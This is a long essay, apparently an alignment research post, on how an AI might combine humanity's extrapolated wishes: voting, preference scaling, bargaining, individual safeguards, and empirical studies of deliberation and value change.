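The most cautious rule is to act only on wishes that every extrapolated person shares. This keeps the result human if the individual results are human, because everything the AI does is something each person wants. But there may be very little that everyone wants. If each of eight billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of rejecting a wish, the chance that nobody rejected it would be about e^−8, or 1 in 3,000. Under this rule, a single person who wanted the world to end could stop the AI from preventing that.

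Doing nothing also favours whoever benefits from the way things are. If Amos the planter has a veto, the AI can't free the people he owns, however many others want it to.

In 2012, PhilGoetz, a forum writer, objected to preserving human values at all. He claimed most people alive believed that women should not have full rights and that gay people deserved persecution or death. He regarded these beliefs as values that more information would not change. He thought his readers shouldn't be trying to preserve values that horrified them.

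Some of those who replied expected extrapolation to remove much of this. Many opponents of gay marriage appeal to a god's commands, and would lose that reason if they learned the god didn't exist. Others might still support traditional roles for men and women without wishing harm on people who didn't fit them. Both replies are plausible for some people, but others may be like the zealot who still wishes for hell after losing his religion.

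Another participant said that CEV would do nothing where people disagreed this much. That didn't reassure a commenter who thought many people would like to see his friends dead. He doubted that humanity shared even one value, since a well-informed psychopath would still want different things. He concluded that CEV would have to either impose the majority's wishes or do nothing. Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay doesn't make clear whether disagreement about an unpopular minority would lead the AI to protect them or to ignore them. If it ignored them, the minority's persecutors would be free to carry on.

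CEV, as Yudkowsky describes it, requires less than complete agreement, so somebody has to choose how much is enough. A few people who think death is good for us could block a cure for ageing if the threshold is too high, while 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1% if it is too low. The extrapolated people can't choose the first threshold, because the AI needs one before it can combine their answers.

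A small team of like-minded people would agree on much more, and one commenter proposed extrapolating only the wishes of the AI's developers, whom he expected to care about everyone else. Another replied that if the developers' extrapolated wishes resembled humanity's, there would be no reason to think that using only theirs was safer. This objection seems right. The proposal appeals most to people who expect the developers' extrapolated wishes to differ from humanity's, and it leaves everyone outside the team dependent on the team's kindness.

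### Following majorities

A voting rule meets the Condorcet criterion if it chooses the option that would beat every other option in a one-to-one vote, whenever there is one. This is reasonable in ordinary elections, but Cederborg asks what it would mean for an AI that combines the wishes of billions of people.

In his example, 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be quite nice, other things being equal, if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That future beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so any rule that meets the criterion must choose it. The forum writer Scott Garrabrant has proposed a version that compares lotteries over outcomes, but the majority then chooses the lottery in which its favourite outcome is certain.

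The criterion doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If each of 51 people gains one point from the harm and each of the other 49 loses 1,000, the group loses 48,949 points overall, but the harm still wins. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared about persecuting people wouldn't risk a civil war to do it. A sufficiently powerful AI removes that risk, so the majority no longer has that reason to hold back.

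The example works even if people disagree about many things, as real people do. It requires only that, for any possible future, the same 51% would slightly prefer that future with the harm added. Any future that beats all the others by majority vote must then include the harm, because a future without the harm would lose to the same future with it. But the majority must agree on the victims, which makes the example less likely, since people who enjoy looking down on others often disagree about whom to look down on.

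Majorities can also do damage without malice. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns that they could ban things they care little about but minorities value highly. Its present-day example is that most rich countries ban distributing MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which it says are arguably not very harmful to society.

### Adding up scaled preferences

An AI could take account of how strongly people feel by scoring each person's preferences and adding up the scores. But different people's scores have no common unit. If Ann scores futures from 0 to 10 and Ben scores them from 0 to 1,000, Ben will win nearly every dispute, so the AI must first put their scores on the same scale. One method is to give everyone's scores the same variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean.

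Cederborg shows how this goes wrong with a man who gives the top score to exactly one option and the bottom score to all the others. Call him Otto. If there are N options and he gives his favourite 1 and the rest 0, his mean score is 1/N. His variance is

(1/N)(1 − 1/N) = (N − 1)/N²,

so his standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is √(N − 1)/N. To give him a standard deviation of 1, the AI divides all his scores by this number. The gap between his favourite and everything else then becomes N/√(N − 1), which is almost exactly √N when N is large.

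If a woman's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is about 1/12, so after scaling, the gap between her best and worst options is about √12, or 3.5. Her gap hardly changes as the number of options grows, but Otto's keeps growing.

| Number of options | Otto's gap | People he can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 29 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | about 289,000 |
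| 10²¹ | 32 billion | about 9 billion |

The last column assumes that everyone else ranks Otto's favourite option last and agrees on the best one. If they disagreed about the best one, he could outweigh even more people. Seventy independent yes-or-no decisions produce more than 10²¹ possible futures, enough for Otto alone to impose on everyone alive the future they rank last.

One person like Otto among billions would be enough. Probably nobody is quite like him today, but extrapolation might produce him, for instance by making a man with one strong passion perfectly single-minded. Cederborg suggests that Otto might care only about having the AI immediately replace itself with one exact design. Ordinary people's wishes are less narrow. Someone who wants a world full of happy people will be almost equally satisfied with many slightly different worlds.

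The result also depends on how finely the AI divides up the options. If it lists a trillion variations of a garden instead of one, Otto gains influence even though nobody's wishes have changed.

A simple repair is to score everyone's best option 1 and their worst option 0. Otto's gap between best and worst is then the same as everyone else's, and in the case of the 51%, the minority's desperate wish to avoid harm would probably outweigh the majority's mild wish to cause it. But this method gives people who dread something extreme less influence over lesser harms. Suppose a woman fears eternal torture so much that the difference between slavery and freedom is only a thousandth of her scale. The AI will give her very little say in whether she is a slave, unless torture is also a realistic option. A man who can't imagine anything worse than slightly lower profits will have far more influence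 over the same question.

### Bargaining and what happens if talks fail

People could also settle their differences by negotiating, or an AI could work out the deal that their extrapolated selves would make. The terms of a deal depend on what each side gets if talks fail. Suppose Hana and Ivo are dividing 100 galaxies, and each wants as many as possible. A well-known solution, from the mathematician John Nash, is to choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, where each person's gain is measured against what they would get without a deal.

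If both get nothing without a deal, they split the galaxies 50–50. If Hana would keep 40 without a deal and Ivo would keep none, she gets 70, because h = 70 maximises (h − 40)(100 − h). Suppose instead that neither would keep any, but Ivo would hurt Hana if talks failed, and she would dislike this as much as losing 40 galaxies. The product is now (h + 40)(100 − h), so Hana gets only 30 and Ivo gets 20 more than in an even split, without having to carry out the harm.

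One model for bargaining on a larger scale is a parliament. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes that someone unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The right choice is the one this parliament would reach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested a moral parliament earlier, and Yudkowsky adapted the idea to CEV, with delegates representing billions of extrapolated people instead of moral theories.

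In this version of CEV, the delegates negotiate as if one of them, chosen at random, would get whatever they want if talks fail. This solves the problem of the 51% majority, because the minority would have a 49% chance of winning, and the majority would surely give up a pleasure it barely cares about to avoid that.

Cederborg found that the lottery gives cruel people more bargaining power. If a man believes that everyone else deserves to suffer, the other delegates have to offer him something to stop him voting for universal suffering. The worse the suffering he wants, the more they will concede.

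A note under *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, apparently by Yudkowsky, puts numbers on this. Suppose 1% of people want everyone else to be in hell, and for the others hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If we score heaven as 1, having nothing as 0 and hell as −100, a failure of the talks is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of the other 99%. They would do slightly better to give the 1% the entire future and keep nothing. The note accepts this as more than enough reason to reject the lottery as a starting point.

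The haters in this example really do want hell, so a rule against making threats wouldn't stop them. Most designers wouldn't have expected the problem from thinking about moral theories. Plenty of people want to hurt other people, but few give any credence to a theory that calls for torturing the other theories.

Removing the lottery brings back the problem of the solid majority. Designers could choose another outcome for failed talks, such as letting everyone keep what they have now. But a commenter on Habryka's post observed that bargaining from present positions would give heads of state and the staff of AI companies far more than an equal share. In 1820, Amos would have begun the talks as the owner of several dozen people, who would have had to bargain with him for their freedom.

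### When trade lets everyone win

Bargaining can also help everyone a great deal. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that groups with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting over who takes everything. Suppose two equally strong groups can each get 80% of what they want from a deal. If they fight instead, each has an even chance of getting everything or nothing, which averages 50%.

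Forethought describes when deals like this could preserve most of the value of the future even if people never agree. That depends largely on whether they want different things. If most people would be satisfied with a happy civilisation in the Milky Way, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere, the majority can take this galaxy and leave the rest to the minority. Each side then gets nearly everything it wanted, even if the minority is small.

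Some disputes can be settled without dividing anything. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create people who are both blissful and wise. But two groups that seem very similar may have less to offer each other. One temple usually can't satisfy people who worship different gods, and each group might gain more by trading with an environmentalist who doesn't care about temples.

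Trade helps least when both sides always want more resources but disagree about the best way to use them, because each has to give up something it values just as much as what it receives. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand ended up with altruistic preferences, about one in a hundred of the people who always want more resources would be altruists. They would mainly compete with people who wanted resources for things such as collecting ever more galaxies.

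Keeping people with conflicting preferences apart helps only those who don't mind what happens elsewhere. In the discussion of PhilGoetz's objection, someone considered giving torturers their own part of the world, where nobody else would meet them. That would satisfy people who only wanted to avoid torturers, but for anyone who wanted there to be no torture, it would be no better than having the torturers next door, and it would not help the victims.

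Threats are the other great danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat millions of them unless a person who does care gives him her galaxies. Forethought calculates that if carrying out threats uses 1% of all resources, the future loses at most two percentage points of its value when bad things count as much as good ones, but is worse than nothing when bad things count 100 times as much.

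The table gives Forethought's rough expectations for whether trade will produce a "mostly great" future, meaning one at least half as good as the best realistic future. These expectations depend on which moral view is correct and on whether people carry out some threats.

| On the correct view, value... | Some threats carried out | No such threats |
|---|---|---|
| levels off, after subtracting bad from good | Likely, unless bad counts much more than good | Likely |
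| levels off separately for good and bad | Unlikely | Likely |
| keeps growing with resources | Uncertain at best | Unlikely |

The last row matters most to anyone who hopes trade will replace agreement, because two people with such views can both be entirely human and still each lose most of what they want. Trade also can't help a view that no one with power holds. Forethought therefore worries about power being concentrated in a small group, which is less likely to include anyone with the right values.

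Nobody now knows what they would want after long reflection, so people might accept a fair procedure for combining everyone's wishes that they would reject once they knew how much they would lose by it. This is a good reason to agree on the procedure before extrapolating those wishes.

### Protecting individuals

One proposed safeguard would let delegates consider only changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off (Pareto improvements). This would stop them voting for hell. But Cederborg points out that anything a powerful AI does will make things worse for someone among billions, if only because some people hate to see others happy. He argues that even doing nothing would fail the test. Doing nothing would pass if it were also the baseline for comparison, but the rule would hardly be more useful if it allowed nothing else.

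Cederborg proposes giving each person meaningful influence over which wishes about her the AI adopts. He described this earlier, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, as a way to change the parliamentary design. The 51% could then no longer decide alone on the AI's goals for the 49%, and the man who wants everyone to suffer would have much less to bargain with. The people Amos owns would also benefit, because they would have a say in the AI's goals for them.

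He thinks this safeguard is necessary but not sufficient, and that it is incompatible with doing what a group wants. His example is a man who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to make him stop enjoying it, and nobody, including him, has any views about personal freedom. An AI that does what the group wants will change him. It would leave him alone if it gave him real influence over which wishes about him it acts on.

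The example shows that a group's wishes don't automatically protect its members. It doesn't show that real people would treat the man this way, since most people value some freedom, at least for themselves. A commenter suggested that humanity's wishes could include boundaries, like those around homes and countries, and that each person's own values would count most within theirs. Cederborg would say that an AI with such boundaries built in no longer follows the group. This dispute is partly about words, but boundaries that designers put in from the start differ in practice from boundaries that exist only if enough extrapolated people want them.

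If you are confident that idealised humanity would choose to leave people alone, you should be willing to write that rule into the AI from the start, because you expect it to change nothing. If you hesitate, you may be less confident than you thought. This argument is weaker for rules you might later want to revise, since Amos could have used it to protect slavery.

The safeguard needs someone to decide whom each wish is about. A mother may want to see her adult son, who wants her never to contact him again, and both wishes concern both of them. An AI could also hurt a woman indirectly, for example by destroying a forest she loves. A human judge with a final veto might catch the worst of these results, but designers would still have to decide which rule to use.

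Minds that don't exist yet have no delegates to represent them when an AI's goals are decided. Even if each living person fully controlled what the AI wanted for that person, people could still adopt the rule in Yudkowsky's example, which lets anyone create innocent minds and torture them.

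## What happens when real people learn more and deliberate?

Nobody has carried out an ambitious idealisation on a real person, so the nearest evidence comes from people who answer questions about their values, argue about politics for a weekend, or study ethics for decades. This evidence helps decide between the range claim and the arbitrariness claim only if it is more likely under one than the other.

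### What people say they value

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared what people in 63 nations said was important to them. They used roughly representative samples of adults from 13 nations or regions within them, plus about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and 19,000 students from 54. Everyone rated more than 50 values as guiding principles in their life, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi sorted the values into ten types and ranked the types by average rating.

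In the 13 nations, benevolence (care for the people one deals with) ranked first. Self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) tied for second. Security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and tradition followed, and power came last. Teachers and students gave very similar rankings. In 83% of the samples, the sample's ranking had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the shared ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

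People may simply have said what sounded good. Schwartz and Bardi reply that answers to this questionnaire are related to behaviour, such as how people vote and which specialty medical students choose. Studies in Finland and Israel also found that people who liked to present themselves well didn't rate values as more important than other people did.

This is a reasonable reply, but even honest answers can leave out a lot. Amos the planter would probably rate benevolence highly and mean it, and so would his abolitionist neighbour. The questionnaire measures how much each man cares about being kind, but not whom he thinks he owes kindness to.

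Averages also hide differences between individuals. Two countries can have the same average even if everyone in one thinks tradition is moderately important, while half the people in the other revere it and half reject it. Schwartz and Bardi themselves stress that people's priorities differ widely, even within one society.

If the range claim is true, we should expect people to share many values before idealisation. But the arbitrariness claim allows this too, because it is about what idealisation does to those values. The survey therefore supports the argument from shared nature more than it supports the range claim.

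Schwartz and Bardi's explanation for the agreement limits even that support. They suggest these priorities are widespread because they help societies function. People who depend on one another have good reason to value kindness above power, but the dictator with nothing to fear, who depends on no one, lacks that reason.

### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 American voters met in Dallas for a long weekend of political discussion called America in One Room. The event was a deliberative poll, in which researchers ask a random sample of people for their opinions, give them good conditions for discussing the issues, and then ask them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

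The voters rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They received briefing papers, checked by advisers with opposing views, that gave arguments for and against each proposal. They talked in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another, then rated the proposals again confidentially. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without taking part.

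Democrats and Republicans were sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals before the weekend, and closer on 22 of them afterwards. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of the changes as statistically significant, including one where the gap hardly shrank but both parties ended up in favour. The table gives average ratings before and after for some of the 26 proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
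|---|---|---|---|
| Accept fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership (a trade agreement) | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |
| Average of all 26 | | | 3.9 → 3.0 |

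Some of these shifts were very large. Democratic support for the savings bond fell from 62% to 21%, and Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to return fell from 79% to 40%. But across all 26 proposals, the average gap between the parties shrank by less than a quarter. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals, where they had been less polarised.

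On refugees, both parties moved in the Democratic direction, Republicans much further than Democrats, so they didn't simply meet in the middle. Both parties also turned against the savings bond. If the range claim is true, this could be because people with similar standards were responding to the same arguments.

The arbitrariness claim can explain it too. The briefing papers and experts may have pushed everyone in one direction wherever they started, just as the rule x' = 0.5x + 0.25 moves every starting value towards 0.5. The organisers tried hard to be fair, but they still chose which arguments people heard.

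Voters who had started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. Someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or come down, so the comparison with the control group is better evidence. It also showed a significant effect on every proposal.

Information alone probably did little. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately, and people who only received information barely changed their opinions. This fits poorly with the argument from material, which is about adding facts and reasoning to a person's existing aims. It fits better with Yudkowsky's phrase "had grown up farther together", since other people seem to have made much of the difference.

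People who deliberate together give each other reasons, but they also feel pressure to agree. The organisers reduced that pressure by keeping the ratings confidential and not asking the groups to reach a decision. Still, each participant spent the whole weekend with the same dozen or so people. Democrats' average rating of how warmly they felt towards Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Warmer feelings may have helped people listen properly or made it unpleasant to keep disagreeing.

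### Ten months later

In July 2020, researchers questioned the same voters again. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) converted everyone's ratings of the 26 polarised proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, participants' average score fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 ten months later. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79 and then fell to 4.34. Compared with the control group, the effect on participants' policy views seems to have disappeared by then.

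The weekend did affect how people voted in the 2020 election. Fishkin and colleagues think this is because it made them more engaged with politics. So a short period of reflection may change what people do a year later, even when most of their opinions have changed back.

Fishkin and colleagues aren't troubled by the reversion, at least when the purpose is to consult the public. They want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, and they expect memories to fade once people return to their usual friends and news. But an AI extrapolating these voters' preferences would have to choose between the opinions they held when they left Dallas and the ones they later went back to. The Dallas opinions are probably better if the voters simply forgot the arguments, but the later ones may be better if the atmosphere of the weekend had swayed them.

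In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want to use deliberation, with help from AI, to discover the "will of humanity" and align powerful systems with it. They follow Thomas Hobbes in treating a person's will as the final judgement that determines a voluntary action. For someone voting in November 2020, that seems to be whatever she thought as she filled in her ballot, even if she had thought more carefully in Dallas. But an idealisation is supposed to find her best judgement, which may not be her last.

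Unlike Gandhi in the pill thought experiment, these voters changed their views a little and then mostly changed back. This is mild evidence against the idea that a small change in someone's opinions will lead to larger and larger ones. But their friends, party and newspapers may have led them to change back, and an idealisation might remove those influences.

### People who reflect for a living

Philosophers have spent far longer than a weekend on moral questions. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 of them, about 80% of whom worked in six English-speaking countries. The 1,785 who completed it said which views they accepted or leaned towards, and could choose more than one.

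They disagreed about the basis of ethics, with 37% favouring virtue ethics (which emphasises good character), 32% deontology (which emphasises duties) and 31% consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes). On a more practical question, 48% thought it permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances and 45% thought it wasn't.

They agreed more on some other questions. Of those who answered a question about abortion, 82% thought it permissible in the first three months of pregnancy. Another question was about the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked, none of them real. Only 13% would enter it and 77% would not, which suggests that Carlsmith's friends who would happily live in convincing illusions are in the minority.

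These results are evidence against the view that reflection would remove most moral disagreement. Some philosophers who eat meat may not know much about animals' minds, but a missing fact probably doesn't explain such an even split. The range claim could still be true, because all these opinions are recognisably human. The most common answers that philosophers wrote in for ethics are recognisably human too. They were pluralism (combining several theories) and particularism (scepticism about general principles).

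A defender of the arbitrariness claim could reply that philosophers usually abandon an argument when its conclusion becomes too strange, which keeps their views close to common opinion. A procedure that followed every argument to its end might lack that restraint. The survey has no data on what the same people thought before they studied philosophy, so it can't show whether reflection brought them together or drove them apart.

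Professional incentives may also add to the disagreement, since a philosopher can make a reputation by defending a view that few others hold. The survey may overstate agreement, because people who find philosophers' usual opinions absurd may never join the profession, and the survey left out non-Western traditions. Some answers may not be settled opinions, given how much the order of cases affected philosophers' judgments in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments.

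### Which value is wiser?

The most direct test of the argument from endorsement is Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman's *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They recruited 500 people who represented the US population by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three awkward questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 interviewed participants about what the chatbot should pay attention to in its answer, then described the value behind what they said. The interviews successfully produced a value for 97% of participants, including some who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

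GPT-4 then wrote stories in which an invented person moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three of these stories and said whether the person had become wiser. "Wiser" meant roughly that the new value clarified what had really mattered in the old one, or balanced the old one against something else important. Where a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, Klingefjord and colleagues drew an arrow from the old value to the new one in a network they call a moral graph.

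The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, a path of arrows that leads back to its start. When participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% thought their value's position was fair. On the abortion question, the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion rose in the ranking as more people's judgements came in. Other participants apparently saw merit in it, even if they had never considered an abortion themselves.

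If the range claim is true, people should agree fairly often about which changes are improvements, but the agreement found here is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems. A graph with 100 arrows drawn at random among 85 values would have, on average, only about one cycle of three or four values, plus several longer ones. The real graph has fewer cycles than that, but not remarkably few. Klingefjord and colleagues also left out conflicts they couldn't resolve, which they say happened about 4% of the time.

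A bigger worry is that GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants may have agreed because the stories were persuasive, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the model's biases could have affected the results. Researchers could test this by showing other people the same stories in reverse, starting with the supposedly wiser value. If those people also approved of the changes, the original agreement would be very weak evidence that participants had recognised a gain in wisdom.

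In 2024, Tessler and colleagues tried using an AI to mediate group deliberation. If a group agrees to an AI's proposal, the proposal may reflect what its members already had in common, or it may be vague enough for everyone to read their own view into it. The group might also have agreed to a quite different proposal if the AI had offered that one first.

The ranking in the moral graph also counts support along a chain. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the judgement in favour of A also adds some weight to D. This assumes that approval carries over from one step to the next, but it may not, as in the case of the doctor and her stockbroker. Klingefjord and colleagues found some evidence that the assumption holds for one step, and say it needs more research. If a majority had approved each change in *Mahatma Armstrong*, the arrows would run through all seven Armstrongs in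 a single line, ending at the one who destroys all life.

Klingefjord and colleagues prefer their method to CEV, which they say treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI has to guess. They want an explicit record of people's values that anyone can inspect. They also hope that a superintelligent AI could add new values to the graph while humans checked its arrows. This would be an advantage over a hidden calculation, as long as people also compared the values several arrows away with their own.

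### Fifteen hours of discussion

These studies test very mild versions of idealisation. The median participant in the moral graph study finished in 15 minutes. Participants in America in One Room discussed each of five subjects in 90-minute sessions, both in small groups and with experts. If each subject had one session of each kind, they spent 15 hours in total, or about 19 minutes per proposal.

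A short study may miss a process that would eventually change people's values a lot. Under the rule x' = 1.5x − 0.5x³, someone who starts at 0.01 moves only to about 0.015 in the first round, though she ends up at 1. Under the rule x' = x, she stays at 0.01. No questionnaire about values could reliably detect a difference of 0.005, so the two rules would look the same after one round.

These questionnaires also couldn't easily detect a very strange change in what people want. The voters in Dallas rated proposals that politicians and other policymakers were already discussing. If the weekend had left one of them with an overwhelming desire for something unrelated to those proposals, his ratings of the minimum wage might not have shown it.

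None of the studies made people more intelligent or gave them control over their own motives, so the studies can't show how often people like Viktor would protect a hatred from what they might learn. The participants also shared a good deal of culture. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their method works in places such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

A longer experiment could answer some of these questions. Researchers could divide similar people into two groups and give each group a different set of briefing papers, choosing sets that people with opposing views consider fair. If the groups ended up with similar opinions, those opinions probably wouldn't depend much on the organisers' choice of papers. If each group's opinions followed its own papers, that choice would explain much of the result.

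The same people could also meet over several weekends. If each weekend moved them half as far as the one before, they would never end up more than twice as far from where they started as they were after the first. If each weekend moved them the same distance in the same direction, twenty weekends would take them twenty times as far as the first. A series of shrinking shifts would be good evidence that discussion leaves people fairly close to where they began, though a procedure that also strengthened some of their motives and weakened others could still take them much further.

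## By what standard would a result count as bad?

Suppose an idealisation takes people much further than a series of weekends could. After centuries of study and discussion, and without being tricked, everyone alive wants to merge into a single contented mind. It would have no friends, children or arguments, and would quietly enjoy itself for as long as the stars lasted.

So far, "bad" has meant bad according to most people alive today, and by that standard the merger is a disaster. But the people who want it have thought about it for far longer than we have. Whether their judgement or ours should count depends on what makes a result good or bad.

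### When the result defines the good

An idealising subjectivist must accept that the merger is good for everyone if everyone's idealised self wants it. She can object only that something went wrong in working out what those selves would want. Perhaps people had a false idea of what merging would be like, or one brilliant speaker had in effect hypnotised the rest. Once she is satisfied that nothing like this happened, she has to drop the objection. She may still feel horrified, but the procedure started from feelings like hers and revised them.

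She doesn't have to approve of every strange result, because this kind of value is relative to a person. If her idealised self would want to stay separate, the merger is bad for her even if it is good for everyone else. She can object to a universe of paperclips for the same reason. But as Carlsmith points out, subjectivists have to accept that a being could reflect flawlessly and still want to cause as much suffering as possible, or to eat bricks. They can't say such a being has made a mistake by its own standards, though they can still fight it.

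### Correcting a watch

Subjectivists have an obvious motive for idealising, because it leaves room for people to be wrong about morality. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) considers the view that an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. On that view, you would already be as morally discerning as possible, and reflection would be a waste of time.

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch doubts that subjectivists, who think our desires make things good, are entitled to idealise those desires. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. But if the time simply were whatever your watch showed, a watch with a dying battery would be exactly right, and a new battery would correct nothing. If our desires make things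 good in much the same way, what reason do subjectivists have to prefer improved desires to the ones we already have?

One answer is that improved desires fit our convictions about what is good for people. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but says many other theories could fit those convictions too, so a theory needs something more in its favour. The philosopher David Lewis had suggested another answer, that we already treat informed desires as better guides. For example, someone unsure about a job tries to imagine it vividly before deciding. Enoch thinks people do this because they assume the job already has a value that they can discover. He concedes that his objection has less force against subjectivists who openly want to revise that assumption. This is a large concession because, as Sobel notes, Brandt, Railton and others offered their theories as roughly that kind of revision.

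Sobel's own answer starts with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavour a woman likes best, testers might have her rinse her mouth between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and change the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoils the first one. They can take these precautions without any opinion about which flavour should win. The precautions do aim at a fact that exists before the test, but that fact is what each flavour is like, not its value. Sobel thinks idealisation works the same way. If you want something only because you have a false picture of it, in a sense you want the thing you imagined and not the real one.

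He also doubts that subjectivists idealise to get the answers they already believe in. Critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, and someone trying to rig the answer would surely have picked a more predictable method.

Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that even if Sobel is right, he has justified only part of what most idealisers want. Sobel's argument supports telling Fred which box contains the diamond, but not weakening Fred's hatred of Steve, since Fred may know exactly what killing Steve would be like and still want to do it. Nor does it support making people more compassionate or consistent. Sobel defends idealisation only for theories of well-being, though he thinks the defence extends to reasons for action. He also accepts that an idealisation loses this defence to the extent that it can't give people an accurate forecast,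 and he had earlier doubted that it could do so for whole lives.

The merger would be even harder to forecast than life as a nun or a trader. Suppose Ruth tries it for a year and then returns. If she remained Ruth throughout, she hasn't experienced a complete merger, and if she didn't, it is unclear how she could know afterwards what it was like. So even a subjectivist who accepts Sobel's reply can doubt that everyone's wish to merge rests on an accurate forecast, though she would have to have the same doubt about her own wish to stay separate.

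### Whose dispositions count?

A theory that bases value on what people would want has to specify which people it means. Smith, Lewis and Johnston each contributed a paper on such theories to the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). They had discussed the subject extensively but still didn't fully agree.

Lewis defines a value as something (of the appropriate category) that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. According to Sobel, those conditions require perfectly accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Lewis also asks who "we" are. If "we" means all humans, a single hermit who would never want to merge could stop the merger from being a value, and might stop nearly everything else from being one too. Smith observes that someone can accept a dispositional definition and still hold that none of our moral judgements are true. If nothing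 fitted the definition, neither the merger nor friendship would be a value.

"What we would be disposed to value" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the dispositions we have now or to those people have at the time. Suppose a chemical leaks into the water supply and changes everyone's brain, so that people who reflect carefully come to want the merger. If value depends on people's dispositions at the time, the chemical has made the merger valuable. If it depends on the dispositions we had before the leak, the merger is no better than it was, and people have lost the ability to see what is wrong with it.

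Judging by our actual dispositions seems to let a subjectivist call the merger bad even when everybody wants it. This works if the chemical made them want it. It doesn't help in the original case if careful reflection only brought out dispositions people had all along, because then our actual dispositions favour the merger. Many idealisations probably both reveal existing dispositions and create new ones. Giving people more neurons, for example, may do either, and it would be hard to tell which had happened.

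The people who drank the water could also fix the standard at *their* actual dispositions. They would then say that we had been too limited to appreciate merging, and by their standard they would be right. Fixing the standard therefore gives each group an equally good way to condemn the other.

### A standard that nobody chose

A moral realist, who believes in moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, doesn't have this difficulty. She can call the merger bad even if every reflective person in history would want it. She also has the ordinary reason for idealising, because she thinks a person's judgement can be wrong about these truths, as a watch can be wrong about the time.

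But a realist should expect good reflection to take people outside the human range wherever humans are mistaken. Suppose contentment is all that matters, and separate lives are an inefficient way to produce it. The wish to merge would then be a moral discovery, and our horror at it a mistake. She can treat the strangeness of a result as evidence against it only if she trusts our present sense of what is good.

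In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) give two reasons to trust human standards less. One is humanity's moral record, which they think suggests that an AI aligned with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. "Just as easily" seems too strong, because the people who campaigned against slavery were also human and probably relied mostly on human standards, although Amos's plantation was just as human as their campaign.

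The other reason is where our values came from. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it (an example Dale and Saad adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce). The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection like the pill. Selection favoured values that helped our ancestors to survive and have children, whether or not those values were correct. Some of these arguments challenge particular values, such as selfishness, the wish for retribution or a preference for our own species, while others challenge morality as a whole.

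A debunker could easily apply this argument to the merger. Each of our ancestors had one body to feed and one set of genes to pass on, so selection probably made them care a lot about where one person ended and the next began. Our horror at merging could be left over from that. But selection presumably also gave us our liking for contentment, as a reward for doing useful things, so the argument weakens our reason for rejecting the merger without giving us a reason to want it.

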